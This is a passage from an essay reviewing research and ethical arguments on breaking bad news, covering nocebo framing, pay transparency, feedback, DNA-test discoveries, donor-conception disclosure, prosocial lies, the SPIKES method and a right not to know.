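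The positive and negative versions state the same fact, but they may leave different impressions. One way to judge whether the positive wording is honest is to ask patients afterwards how likely they think a headache is. If they say 20% after the negative version and 11% after the positive one, the positive version has informed them better. If they say 3% after the positive version, it has misled them, even though it was true.

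The nocebo effect makes this harder, because the true risk depends partly on what the patient believes. Suppose that a drug's chemistry gives 6% of people a headache, and that each extra percentage point of risk that patients expect adds 0.4 points to the share who get one:

actual risk = 6% + 0.4 × expected risk.

If the doctor tells patients that 20% of them will get a headache and they believe her, 14% will. If she says 5%, 8% will. The actual rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the figure she gives, so only 10% will turn out to be true once patients have heard it (6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10). She could spare some patients a headache by giving a lower figure, but she would be deceiving them.

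Better framing could help without deception by weakening the link between expectation and symptoms. If a calmer explanation halved the strength of that link from 0.4 to 0.2, fewer people would get a headache, and the doctor could honestly give a lower figure of 7.5%.

The doctor could also explain the nocebo effect by telling patients that some side effects come from expecting them, and that these symptoms are real but often harmless. This would let her be open about why she is choosing her words carefully. A patient who would feel tricked on learning the reason for a particular wording has probably not been treated honestly. But a patient might dismiss a serious reaction as imagined, so the doctor would still have to say plainly which symptoms need urgent attention.

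Similar framing might work for gene results. According to Medical Xpress, Alia Crum, one of the psychologists behind the experiments with false results, has asked how to deliver genetic information so that it motivates people without harming their bodies or feelings. A counsellor could tell a healthy APOE carrier that the result concerns her risk of a future disease and doesn't mean her memory has begun to fail. It would be wrong to tell her that the result doesn't matter, or to promise that exercise will protect her, because that would comfort her only as long as she believed something false.

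## Learning about pay, performance and family

An employee who learns that she earns less than her colleagues may be upset, even though her pay hasn't changed, because the news changes where she thinks she stands. Learning about a poor exam rank or an unknown half-sister can be upsetting in a similar way. These facts don't put anyone in danger, so they cause little of the dread that matters so much with Huntington's or Alzheimer's.

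### Colleagues' pay

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, put the pay of the state's public employees on a searchable website. The figures had always been public, but people had needed to request them in writing. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, used the website to run, in effect, a disclosure trial. They emailed randomly chosen staff at three University of California campuses to ask whether they knew about the site, thereby telling them it existed. A few days later they surveyed all staff at the three campuses about their jobs.

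Nearly half of the people who got the email had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who didn't get it. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the people who used the site because of the email checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

Among staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The email did not make staff who earned more than the median any more satisfied. The effects were concentrated among staff in the lowest-paid quarter of each department.

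These figures average over everyone who got the email, including people who never looked. The email raised use of the site by 28 percentage points. If it affected people only by getting them to look, then among low earners who looked because of the email, looking raised the share who were very likely to job-hunt by about 15 points (4.3 / 0.28). People who care a lot about their rank probably looked first, so others might have reacted less to looking.

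Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and the email's mention of "pay inequality" might itself have annoyed low earners. To check this, Card and colleagues sent other staff a similarly worded email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. This email lowered the response rate by a similar amount but had no significant effect on low earners' satisfaction or plans.

The results fit a theory in which people care directly about how their pay compares and mind being below the middle much more than they enjoy being above it. They don't fit the theory that low earners take the news well because their colleagues' higher pay suggests they may get a raise. Rank also mattered more than the size of the gap. A clerk who earns $500 less than the next-lowest earner in her department may therefore mind more than one who earns $5,000 less than the median but has many colleagues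 below her.

### What workers and employers did next

A bad week at work could be worth it if it leads to a better job. Card and colleagues checked the campus directories two to three years later to see who had left. In the lowest-paid quarter, people who got the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 4.9. They also found no sign that the email had led to raises for low earners by 2010. California was in a severe recession, so jobs and raises were scarce, and many of the staff who weren't sent the email had probably heard about the website by then.

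The trial was therefore much better at measuring the immediate harm of knowing than any later benefit. Card and colleagues acknowledge that low earners' prospects might have improved even while their satisfaction fell.

About a third of US companies at the time had contracts that forbade staff to discuss their pay. Disclosure in the trial upset low earners without pleasing high earners, which may explain why. Card and colleagues also cite an argument by the economists Leif Danziger and Eliakim Katz that firms use secrecy to discourage people from changing jobs, which raises profits. If so, not knowing what colleagues earn may keep low earners content while holding down their pay.

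Norway's tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so people could look up the incomes of their neighbours as well as their colleagues. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. A happiness gap of half a point on a ten-point scale, for example, would grow to about 0.65 points.

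A wider gap doesn't show that Norwegians became less happy on average, because richer people may have gained as much happiness as poorer people lost. Access to the records also wasn't randomly assigned, so the estimate assumes that nothing else widened the gap at the same time, though Perez-Truglia checked this in several ways.

From 2014, Norwegians could find out who had looked up their records. According to an article by the American Economic Association, this might stop people from snooping on friends while still letting them search when they had a good reason. A worker could still find out whether her employer underpays her, and fewer people would come across a comparison they could do nothing about.

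### Feedback on performance

Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* summarises their 1996 meta-analysis of 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance on average, but performance was lower with feedback in more than a third of the comparisons.

Some of those falls must be due to chance. If feedback always improved performance by 0.2 standard deviations, and each study compared 20 people who got it with 20 who didn't, about a quarter of the studies would still show a fall. The one-third figure therefore overstates how often feedback does harm, but chance wouldn't explain why some kinds of feedback worked worse than others.

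Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback can shift people's limited attention from the task to themselves. A student who is wondering whether she is stupid has less attention left for the next problem, and her feelings may interfere too. Praise can also distract her by making her think about how clever she is. In the meta-analysis, both praise and destructive criticism made feedback less effective. On average, feedback had the same effect whether it told people they had succeeded or failed, which is surprising if we expect the truth to do most harm to people with inflated views of themselves.

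This theory gives a reason to be careful about telling students their rank. The psychologist Edward Thorndike noted in 1913 that school grades can impede learning, and suggested this was partly because they compare pupils with one another and partly because they are not specific enough. A girl who is told she came 25th out of 30 doesn't learn which mistakes to correct. Rank is also bound to disappoint some students, because half the class will be in the bottom half even if everyone improves.

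More specific feedback can also do harm. Before computers, the psychologist Sidney Pressey built a device that immediately showed students whether each multiple-choice answer was right. It usually helped them learn, but in some cases, such as Russian vocabulary, they learned less.

Feedback worked best on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most need it may benefit least. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with a goal agreed in advance, which keeps attention on the task. They also criticise an influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their work. People may want information that makes them perform worse, and a student might work less hard after good news and be happier for it.

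### Surprises from DNA tests

Some companies compare their customers' DNA and tell them which other customers they are related to. *Family secrets* (Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 23,196 people who had used such services in October 2020. Their average age was 63, and most had signed up out of curiosity or to build a family tree. The table covers four of the more personal discoveries. People in neither "consequences" column reported neutral consequences or none.

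| What they learned | People | Mostly good consequences | Mostly bad consequences | "No longer feel like myself" | "Feelings about myself finally make sense" | Regret about using the service (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent isn't their biological parent | 646 | 52% | 17% | 14% | 45% | 15 |
| They have an unknown sibling | 1,171 | 73% | 5% | 4% | 29% | 7 |
| They are adopted | 244 | 65% | 9% | 4% | 44% | 10 |
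| They are donor-conceived | 59 | 47% | 17% | 20% | 51% | 18 |

Even people who learned that a parent wasn't their biological parent were about three times as likely to report mostly good consequences as mostly bad ones. For some, the discovery may have explained why they had always felt out of place.

But fewer than 4% of the roughly one million people invited to take the survey responded. People whose families had fallen apart might have been less likely to respond, or especially keen to tell their stories. Every respondent had also chosen to take a DNA test. Those who gave more reasons for using the service, such as searching for a parent, tended to regret it less, so the same news might be harder on someone who suspected nothing.

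The discoveries had practical benefits as well. Of the 14,134 people who learned something new about themselves or their relatives, 904 (6%) later discussed a disease or health condition with a doctor. One stopped taking a medicine after learning of an allergy to it. Outcomes also depended on how relatives responded. Of the people who tried to contact a newly discovered sibling, 92% got a reply, compared with 61% of those who tried to contact a father. One person sought counselling after relatives rejected them. The survey asked only about consequences for the customer, so it leaves out effects on other people, such as a mother whose affair came to light.

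### Learning early or late about donor conception

Most of these customers were well into adulthood and had to revise a settled idea of their families. To separate the effect of the fact from the effect of learning it late, we need people who have known it since childhood. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have followed, since infancy, a group of children born through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy. *The role of age of disclosure of biological origins* (Ilioi, Blake and colleagues, 2016) reports how 87 of these families and 54 families with naturally conceived children were doing when the children were 14.

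By the mothers' accounts, children who knew about their origins were doing about as well as children who didn't, and as well as the naturally conceived children. The researchers couldn't ask the children who didn't know, since the questions might have revealed the secret. The main differences were between families who had told their children early and those who had told them late. The table shows average scores for problems in the family, where 30 is the threshold for a clinical problem, and for the child's well-being, where higher is better.

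| When the parents told the child | Families | Family problems, according to the mother | Family problems, according to the child | Child's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By age 3 | 21 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Age 4 to 6 | 25 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| Age 7 to 14 | 10 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 3.4 |
| Not yet | 31 | 12.9 | – | – |

Only ten families had told late, and late telling may not have caused their problems. Mothers who get on well with their children may find it easier to tell them. Surrogacy families also tended to tell earlier, so something else about surrogacy might explain why the early group looked better. When the researchers filmed mothers and children planning a holiday together, they saw no difference between families that had told early and late, and the children's emotional and behavioural problems didn't differ either.

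Families who told late reported more problems than families who hadn't told at all. The difference could easily be chance, or perhaps secrets are more likely to come out in families already in trouble. Either way, the study doesn't show that telling a teenager is better than staying silent.

*A longitudinal study of families formed through third-party assisted reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared 65 of the same families, when the children were 20, with 52 families who had conceived without help. According to The Independent, there was still no difference in well-being or family relationships, and the findings suggest that parents should tell children about their origins before they start school. By age 20, all the surrogacy parents and 88% of the egg donation parents had told their children, but only 42% of the sperm donation parents had, according to Medical Xpress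 (2023).

### The fact and the deception

A woman who learns at 35 that her father isn't her genetic father has at least three reasons to be upset: she has no genetic tie to him, she has to rethink her life story, and her parents have deceived her for decades. A child who has known since the age of three has to cope only with the missing genetic tie. Such children do about as well as others at 14, so the missing tie alone probably does little lasting harm.

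The deception is harder to separate from the rethinking because they usually occur together. People who found out by accident often say that the secrecy hurt them more than the fact did, according to *Direct to consumer genetic testing and gamete donor conception*. They may be right, though people can misjudge what upset them. A cleaner test would be to study people who have as much to rethink but were not lied to, such as adults who learn that a hospital accidentally swapped them at birth without their parents' knowledge.

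If the deception does most of the harm, parents have a strong reason to tell a young child. But if they have already kept the secret for 30 years, telling their daughter now will also reveal the deception. Nagel argues that betrayal is bad for a person even before she discovers it. If he's right, their silence doesn't spare her all of the harm, though it may spare her the pain of finding out.

Donor-conceived children may find out even if their parents say nothing. In *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a Belgian study of donor-conceived adults, 56% had learned how they were conceived at the age of 12 or later. Of these late learners, 17% worked it out themselves and 19% heard it from third parties. Suppose hearing the truth from her parents would lower the daughter's well-being by 10 points, and discovering it by accident would lower it by 25. If never finding out would do her no harm,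 telling her is better for her whenever the chance of accidental discovery is above 40% (10 / 25). That chance has been growing with the spread of consumer DNA testing. Guerrini and colleagues report that the major consumer databases held about 5.5 million profiles in early 2017 and an estimated 38 million in 2021.

### A loss, or the price of an accurate view?

The low earners in California became less satisfied when they learned their pay was low, though the pay itself hadn't changed. A hedonist would count their drop in satisfaction as a loss unless something better follows, such as a higher-paid job. The survey came days after the email, so we don't know how long the dissatisfaction lasted.

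On a desire theory, much of the harm came before the news. If an employee wanted to earn as much as her colleagues, that desire was already unmet before the website showed her their pay. If she also wanted to know where she stood, looking satisfied that desire. But she may also want to enjoy her job, and knowing could make that harder. The low regret scores in the DNA survey suggest that most people were glad they had looked, or at least didn't regret it, although one respondent wrote that "Truth is not always better."

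If knowledge is good in itself, there is a stronger case that learning about your family is worth any distress it causes than that learning your salary rank is, because who your parents are is part of your history and your rank in a department may change next year. Fletcher argues that it is bad for people to misunderstand seriously bad events in their lives. That argument would apply only in part here, since being donor-conceived isn't a misfortune, though being deceived about it for decades may be.

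People may also end up less happy without being better informed about what matters to them. Card and colleagues found that the effect on plans to look for another job was concentrated among low earners who hadn't been at the university long. Some of them may have earned less simply because they were new. If they concluded from the true figures that their employer didn't value them, they came away with a false belief.

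## How honest messages are received, and how delivery changes that

The Californian staff learned from a website how their pay compared. More often, an unwelcome truth comes from another person, who decides whether to speak by guessing how the listener will take it. Psychologists have compared these guesses with what happens when people do speak.

### Three days of honesty

In *You can handle the truth* (2018), Emma Levine and Taya Cohen randomly assigned people to be completely honest, kind, or just conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Other people only imagined doing this. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, people predicted that honesty would make them less happy than kindness or awareness and strain their relationships. Those who tried being honest enjoyed it more, felt closer to others and did less damage than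 predicted. Predictions about kindness and awareness weren't overly pessimistic in the same way, so people seem to fear honesty in particular.

*People can afford to be more honest than they think*, from UChicago News, describes two laboratory experiments in which people honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. The conversations went better than expected. Levine and Cohen conclude that avoiding honesty may be a mistake, which fits the wider evidence that people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

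But people told to be honest for three days still choose most of what they talk about. A woman could follow that instruction without telling her sister that the sister's husband is having an affair. So the experiment is better evidence about candour in ordinary conversation than about volunteering serious bad news.

Later work on relationships mostly agrees with Levine and Cohen. *How honesty shapes the personal and interpersonal benefits of gratitude* (Le et al., 2026) summarises research finding that honesty in difficult conversations tends to help relationships more than it harms them. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) adds that honesty can damage a relationship when it causes needless harm, as when a guest says that dinner was bad.

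### Feedback that people want and don't get

Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*, began by sending researchers onto a university campus with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces. Of the 155 people who took a survey from them and admitted to noticing the mark, only four told the researcher about it. Many of the others said they hadn't wanted to seem rude or to embarrass the researcher. Only 3% of the reasons people gave concerned how speaking up might help her.

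Five experiments then measured how much people wanted to hear about a problem and how much others thought they wanted to. The table compares the average ratings out of 10.

| Situation | People | Tellers' guess | Receivers' own wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined problems at work | 721 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Remembered mistakes | 398 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Real feedback between friends, roommates or partners | 100 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
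| Remembered mistakes that nobody had pointed out | 273 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| A speech contest with a $50 prize | 204 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

In the third experiment, 86% of receivers would have chosen to get the feedback, but only 48% of tellers would have chosen to give it. The gap in the first experiment was larger for serious problems, such as repeated errors in a report, than for minor ones, such as a sweat stain, so people may be most reluctant to speak up about the problems that matter most. Close friends' guesses weren't significantly more accurate.

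Tellers mainly underestimated how useful the feedback would be. In the fourth experiment, some tellers first imagined having made the mistake themselves, which raised their average guess from 4.2 to 5.8. Imagining that someone else would give the feedback raised it only to 5.1. Both groups' guesses were well below the receivers' 7.8.

Abi-Esber and colleagues used the two experiments with live feedback to check whether people who say they want feedback regret getting it. In the speech contest, receivers valued the comments slightly more afterwards than they had expected to (7.6 against 7.2). Among the friends and partners, the average fell from 7.1 to 6.6, though that change could be due to chance.

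The contest provides weaker evidence that the feedback worked. Speakers who got more constructive comments improved more between their practice speech and their final one (a correlation of .23). But speakers who gave worse practice speeches also got more of these comments (−.22), and they had more room to improve.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after a university investigation found she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. The paper credits her with helping to develop the ideas and write the text, not with running the experiments or analysing the data.

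By design, these experiments covered only problems that the person didn't know about, could fix and would benefit from fixing. They show that people underestimate the demand for useful criticism, but not that people want facts they can do nothing about, such as the date of a partner's death.

### When a lie earns trust

Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that the effect of well-meant lies on trust depends on the kind of trust. In their first experiment, a "sender" saw a coin land on heads and told a participant either the truth or a lie. The participant then had to name the side without knowing what each answer paid. A correct answer paid the sender $2 and the participant nothing, while a wrong answer paid the sender $1.75 and the participant $1. By lying, the sender gave up 25 cents to get the participant a dollar.

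After learning this, participants received a dollar, which they could keep or pass to the same sender. If they passed it, it grew to $3, and the sender could return half or keep everything. Of the 121 participants, 56% of those whose sender had lied passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose sender had told the truth. In a second experiment, participants saw only how the sender had treated someone else, so they had no favour to repay. They still trusted the liars more (39% against 21%).

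In these games, the honest sender was also the selfish one. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and selfishness separately, good intentions greatly increased this kind of trust and lying made no difference to it, so a well-intentioned sender would have earned as much of it by telling the truth as by lying.

Their last experiment used a game in which players decided whether to rely on what someone told them or check it. Trust fell even when the lies were told to help people. According to Levine, you may trust a kind liar to help you in future, but you will be less likely to believe what she says.

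That loss can fall on people who never needed a lie. Suppose 60% of the presentations in an office are good, and a colleague praises all of those and, out of kindness, half of the bad ones. Only 75% of the presentations she praises are then good (60 of every 80). A nervous speaker who has done well can't take her praise at face value, as he could if she praised only good work.

Honest people don't always mean well. Levine and Munguia Gomez (*"I'm Just Being Honest"*, 2020) found in five experiments that people were more willing to harm others for their own gain when they could do it by being honest. Even people with nothing to gain tended to avoid finding out how their honesty would affect others.

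### Lies that depend on a guess

The lie about the coin clearly helped the participant, because a dollar is better than nothing. The benefit of most kind lies is less clear. A man who tells a colleague that her weak presentation was excellent is guessing that she would rather feel good than improve.

*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) examined this difference in seven studies with 2,260 people. People appreciated lies that plainly left them better off, but resented lies that required the liar to guess what was good for them. In the second case, they doubted that the liar meant well, felt he had taken a decision away from them, and thought he had misjudged what they wanted.

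People objected even when the lie got them the outcome they preferred, so a wrong guess about what they wanted can't be the whole problem. The liar could repair only some of the damage by explaining his good intentions. In a study of imagined scenarios described in Chicago Booth Review, people thought it less moral to praise a colleague's presentation falsely if she hadn't said she preferred comfort to candour. A liar can avoid much of the resentment by first asking which the person prefers.

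### When people approve of being deceived

Levine has also studied when people think deception is acceptable. They weigh how much the truth would hurt now against how much good it could do later, and many endorse a lie when the truth would hurt and do no good. For example, most people think a colleague in an ugly suit should hear the truth if he asks how he looks the day before a big presentation, but they are much more likely to accept a lie if he asks just before it and has nothing to change into.

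People apply the same rule to themselves. One participant, quoted by Chicago Booth Review, wanted an honest answer about their appearance before leaving home but not once they were out, when "my night would be ruined". Timing matters because it determines whether the person can still use the truth.

Staying silent as a compromise between lying and telling a painful truth may please the speaker more than the listener. Levine found that when the truth would hurt, speakers often prefer silence to a comforting lie, while listeners would rather hear the lie. A patient whose doctor avoids her prognosis gets no comfort and may suspect the worst. But this finding compares lies with silence, not with the truth, and most doctors and patients think a cancer doctor should give the diagnosis gently but frankly.

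People can approve of particular lies and still want a friend who never lies. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, attribute this preference to a desire to avoid harmful lies. Someone who lies whenever she thinks it's kind will sometimes be wrong, and her listeners can't easily tell when she is.

### How doctors learn to break bad news

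Doctors can't reliably guess what a patient wants to hear, so medical schools and cancer centres teach them to ask. The best-known method, SPIKES, dates from 2000 and has six steps.

1. **Setting:** the doctor finds a private room, sits down, and invites the patient to bring someone.
2. **Perception:** she asks what the patient already understands about the illness, which reveals false hopes and unspoken fears.
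3. **Invitation:** she asks how much the patient wants to know. If he doesn't want details, she offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative.
4. **Knowledge:** she warns him that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small pieces, checking that he follows.
5. **Emotions:** she stops to let him react, and acknowledges what he feels before going on.
6. **Strategy and summary:** she sets out what can happen next and agrees a plan with him.

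The third step deals with paternalistic lies, since the patient decides how much to hear. But if the doctor asks "How much would you like to know?" only when the news is bad, the patient can infer the news from the question. She can avoid this by asking every patient when she orders the test.

In randomised trials, clinicians trained in these skills generally show more empathy and ask more open questions, but the benefits to patients have been much harder to detect. In one large American trial, patients rated trained junior doctors and nurses no better at communicating than those without the training, and the trained group's patients had slightly more symptoms of depression. More of those patients may have understood how ill they were, or the training may have been poor. Trials like this also include many patients who never have a difficult conversation during the study, which dilutes any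 effect.

Researchers can test the effect of delivery by keeping the facts the same. In one experiment, women watched a recorded consultation about treatment for advanced breast cancer. Those whose version included about 40 extra seconds of compassion from the doctor were less anxious afterwards. The women were not hearing news about themselves, as people in the REVEAL trial of shorter counselling were, so the effect on a real patient could be larger or smaller.

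### Results that arrive before the doctor calls

Since April 2021, a US federal rule has generally required healthcare providers to let patients see their test results online without delay. Many people now open a scan or biopsy report on their phones before a doctor has explained it, which skips nearly every step of SPIKES. After the change, patients at one American medical centre saw a much larger share of their results before their clinicians did, and they sent many more messages soon after opening a result.

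In a large survey of patients at four American medical centres, nearly everyone wanted to keep getting test results immediately, including nearly all of those whose latest result was abnormal. Most didn't report extra worry, but extra worry before a clinician contacted them was more common among patients with abnormal results.

Patients could sensibly want immediate release even though it makes some of them suffer. Suppose a doctor will call two days after a result is ready. Waiting lowers a patient's well-being by 3 points a day, and knowing a bad result without an explanation lowers it by 10 points a day. Immediate release leaves a patient with good news 6 points better off (2 × 3) and a patient with bad news 14 points worse off (2 × (10 − 3)). If one result in ten is bad, patients gain 4 points on average (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14). With these numbers, waiting for the call would be better on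 average only if more than 30% of results were bad.

The survey can't show whether immediate release leaves patients better off. Everyone in it had chosen to look at a result online, so it left out people who waited for the call. A trial could randomly assign patients to see results at once or after a conversation. Everyone would soon learn the truth, so the trial would avoid the ethical problem of hiding a diagnosis.

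Some US states now require a short delay before patients can see results that are likely to reveal cancer. The delay protects patients who would otherwise open a frightening report alone at night, but it keeps others waiting for good news. The federal rule lets providers withhold a result at the patient's request, so a doctor ordering a biopsy can ask whether the patient wants to read the report as soon as it is ready or hear the result from the doctor first.

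## The right not to know in ethics and law

A right not to know would let a patient refuse to learn her biopsy result, and her doctors would have to keep it from her. This goes further than choosing how to learn the result, as a patient does when she asks to hear it from her doctor. Many people want to refuse some kinds of news, but wanting to doesn't automatically give them a right to. Three international texts recognise a right not to know, but philosophers disagree about whether it exists.

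### What the texts protect

The strongest statement of the right not to know is in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention. Article 10 entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) has a narrower provision about genetic tests. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* (1981, last reaffirmed in 2015) gives patients the right not to be informed only if they explicitly request it.

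| | Council of Europe | UNESCO | World Medical Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person may refuse to hear | Any information about her health | Genetic test results and their consequences | Information about her health |
| When doctors may tell her anyway | If national law allows it, in exceptional cases for her own good, or to protect others | No exception specific to this right | To protect another person's life |
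| When doctors may withhold what she wants to know | In exceptional cases for her own good, if national law allows it | Not covered | If telling her would seriously endanger her life or health |
| Legal force | Binds the states that ratify it | None | None |

The convention took effect in December 1999, and 29 states were party to it in 2021, according to the European Court of Human Rights. The United Kingdom, Germany and the United States were not among them. *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know* (Mirshekari and Zargari, 2025) describes the right's enforcement as inconsistent and its legal position as a grey zone.

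According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention, a patient can, for example, validly consent to the removal of a cyst while refusing to find out what kind it is. German law seems to be stricter. Teichman, Talley and colleagues write in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* that patients there must understand, in general terms, a procedure and its level of risk before they can consent to it.

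The right not to know has wide exceptions. The Council of Europe accepts that national law may let a doctor override a patient's refusal to be told about a predisposition when the patient needs to know to prevent the disease. The right is therefore more secure when the information has little practical use, as with Huntington's, than when it could save the patient's life.

### Who decides to keep quiet

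Doctors have long claimed what lawyers call therapeutic privilege, the power to withhold bad news for the patient's own good. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By the late 1970s, 97% of doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them.

Therapeutic privilege and the right not to know can both lead a doctor to withhold information, but the doctor decides under the first and the patient decides under the second. If a patient asks for her prognosis and her doctor thinks it would devastate her, only therapeutic privilege could justify withholding it. The right not to know requires him to withhold the prognosis if she refuses it, even if he thinks she could bear it.

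Doctors' privilege to withhold information still exists as an exception. The Council of Europe gives the example of a prognosis of death that could seriously worsen a patient's condition if she heard it immediately. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors may withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but warned them not to abuse this exception. The judges also accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks of a treatment.

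A doctor who invokes therapeutic privilege is predicting that the truth will harm the patient. The REVEAL trials suggest that doctors who expect bad news to cause lasting anxiety or depression will often be wrong, so he would need evidence about the patient, such as a recent suicide attempt. The privilege also makes silence alarming, as with Caplin and Leahy's kindly doctor, because patients may take it to mean bad news. A patient can avoid that problem by refusing a result before anyone knows it, because her doctor would then say nothing whether the result was good or bad.

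### Can ignorance serve autonomy?

The bioethicist Roberto Andorno bases the right not to know on autonomy, a person's control over her own life. In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) recount Andorno's example of Peter, who takes part in a study but declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's. If the researchers tell him anyway, they override his decision about his own life, even if they mean well.

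Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, information and autonomy*, reply that autonomy usually supports telling. They distinguish autonomy from liberty, because someone who refuses a result gets what she wants but lacks facts she needs to run her life. Lisa, for example, might take a job with a generous pension at 60 that she would have turned down had she known she would be ill by 45. The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes similarly argues that a right to direct one's own life can't also be a right to leave it to chance.

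Davies and Savulescu answer by distinguishing the decision whether to get information from later decisions that would use it. Lisa has watched her mother live with Huntington's and knows her own odds, so she can make a well-informed decision to refuse the test. Her later choices about work and children will be less informed as a result, but the decision to refuse is still her own. Savulescu and a different co-author had previously argued that choosing how one's life should go requires true beliefs.

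They also argue that autonomy comes in degrees. Suppose Elizabeth, in the nineteenth century, and Joe, today, each have a parent with Huntington's and don't know whether they carry the gene. If Joe lacks autonomy because he doesn't know, then so did Elizabeth and everyone else at risk before the test existed. If we count Elizabeth as autonomous because she had no way to find out, then the invention of the test took away Joe's autonomy, even though he knows more than she did. It is more plausible that both have some autonomy, and that Joe could have more but may already have enough.

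This reply seems right to me in Joe's case, but it doesn't cover people who have no idea what they are refusing.

A patient whose doctor says only that something has come up in her tests can't weigh what she would lose by hearing no more. Davies and Savulescu use John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought we may stop him to warn him, but must let him cross once he understands the danger. On this view, a patient must know at least what kind of information she is turning down.

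They then suppose that the traveller knows the bridge is rickety, and that an engineer who has tested it offers to tell him whether it will hold his weight. Refusing would be bizarre unless he had to cross either way. But the traveller can stay off the bridge, whereas Lisa can't avoid the disease if she carries the gene, so her refusal is easier to understand than his would be.

Other philosophers deny that ignorance undermines autonomy. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, argues that someone who declines a genetic test can still shape her own life. Taylor, in *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance*, goes further, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous, though there may be other reasons to offer people information.

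Part of the disagreement is about the word "right". Harris and Keywood mean a claim that trumps competing claims, and they don't think doctors must always force information on unwilling patients. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, means a claim that deserves significant priority but can be overridden by an equally weighty one. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, would call it a preference, to be considered alongside others. The choice among these views affects how good a reason a doctor needs before telling a patient something she has refused to hear.

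Harris (2020) adds in *Is there a right not to know?* that such a right would conflict with free speech. This objection would be serious if the right bound everyone, since Lisa's cousin could then wrong her by mentioning his own test result. But the right Davies defends binds only medical professionals, who already accept limits on what they may say about patients.

### Privacy and harm

Autonomy offers little guidance when someone has never said whether they want to know. The legal scholar Graeme Laurie prefers to base the right on privacy, which can protect a person from intrusion even if she hasn't thought to object. Progress Educational Trust's *Duty and not Discretion?* defends a presumption against volunteering genetic information unless there is very strong evidence that it would help, for example because a treatment exists. Its reasoning is that assuming people want to know is as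 paternalistic as assuming they don't, so anyone who wants to tell them should have to justify it.

This approach makes sense for an untreatable disease. Its weakness is that someone who would have wanted the information can't ask for it if she doesn't know it exists.

The argument from harm is that some news hurts and may do no good. Critics quoted by Davies reply that the harm is often "transient and mild". The average results of the REVEAL trials support the critics, but few people who would exercise a right not to know would have volunteered for those trials.

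Other people also cause some of the harm. Davies and Savulescu cite a study in which women were assaulted, and some were driven to suicide, after others discovered that they had HIV. Keeping the results confidential could have prevented some of this even if the women had learned them. News can also harm by misleading. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* describes a hypothetical person who gives up hiking because of a genetic finding whose meaning nobody yet understands. This harm comes from a mistaken inference, so the example supports withholding findings that aren't yet knowledge more than it supports a right not to know.

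### When other people depend on the answer

Rhodes argues that people sometimes have a duty to learn about their genes. In *Genetic Ignorance, Moral Obligations and Social Duties*, Takala and Häyry (2000) trace her argument to Kant's view of autonomy and Aristotle's view of friendship. They reply that these ideas may guide private morality but are a poor basis for public policy. They instead apply Mill's principle of preventing harm and conclude that people probably have a right to remain ignorant in the cases she describes.

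Davies accepts that there can be a duty to know. A man who refuses his HIV result but keeps having sex puts his partners at risk. He adds that a patient who ignores a treatable illness may need more expensive care later, at other taxpayers' expense. But he denies that a duty to know rules out a right not to be told. For example, an infertile man has a duty to tell his wife, who is hoping to conceive, but his doctor may still have to keep his secret. A doctor also can't easily tell whether a patient's reasons for refusing are good, though she may remind him in general terms of the risks of not knowing. Davies thinks the right can still give way when someone else faces serious harm.

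Family members can also have conflicting interests in the same test. Suppose Lisa's child grows up and wants to know whether he has the Huntington's gene. His risk is 25%, half of hers. If he carries the gene, then she almost certainly does too. If he doesn't, her risk falls from one in two to one in three. She could therefore learn about her own status against her wishes if he exercises his right to know, even if his doctor never speaks to her. The Council of Europe leaves it to national law to balance such interests.

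### When the question gives away the answer

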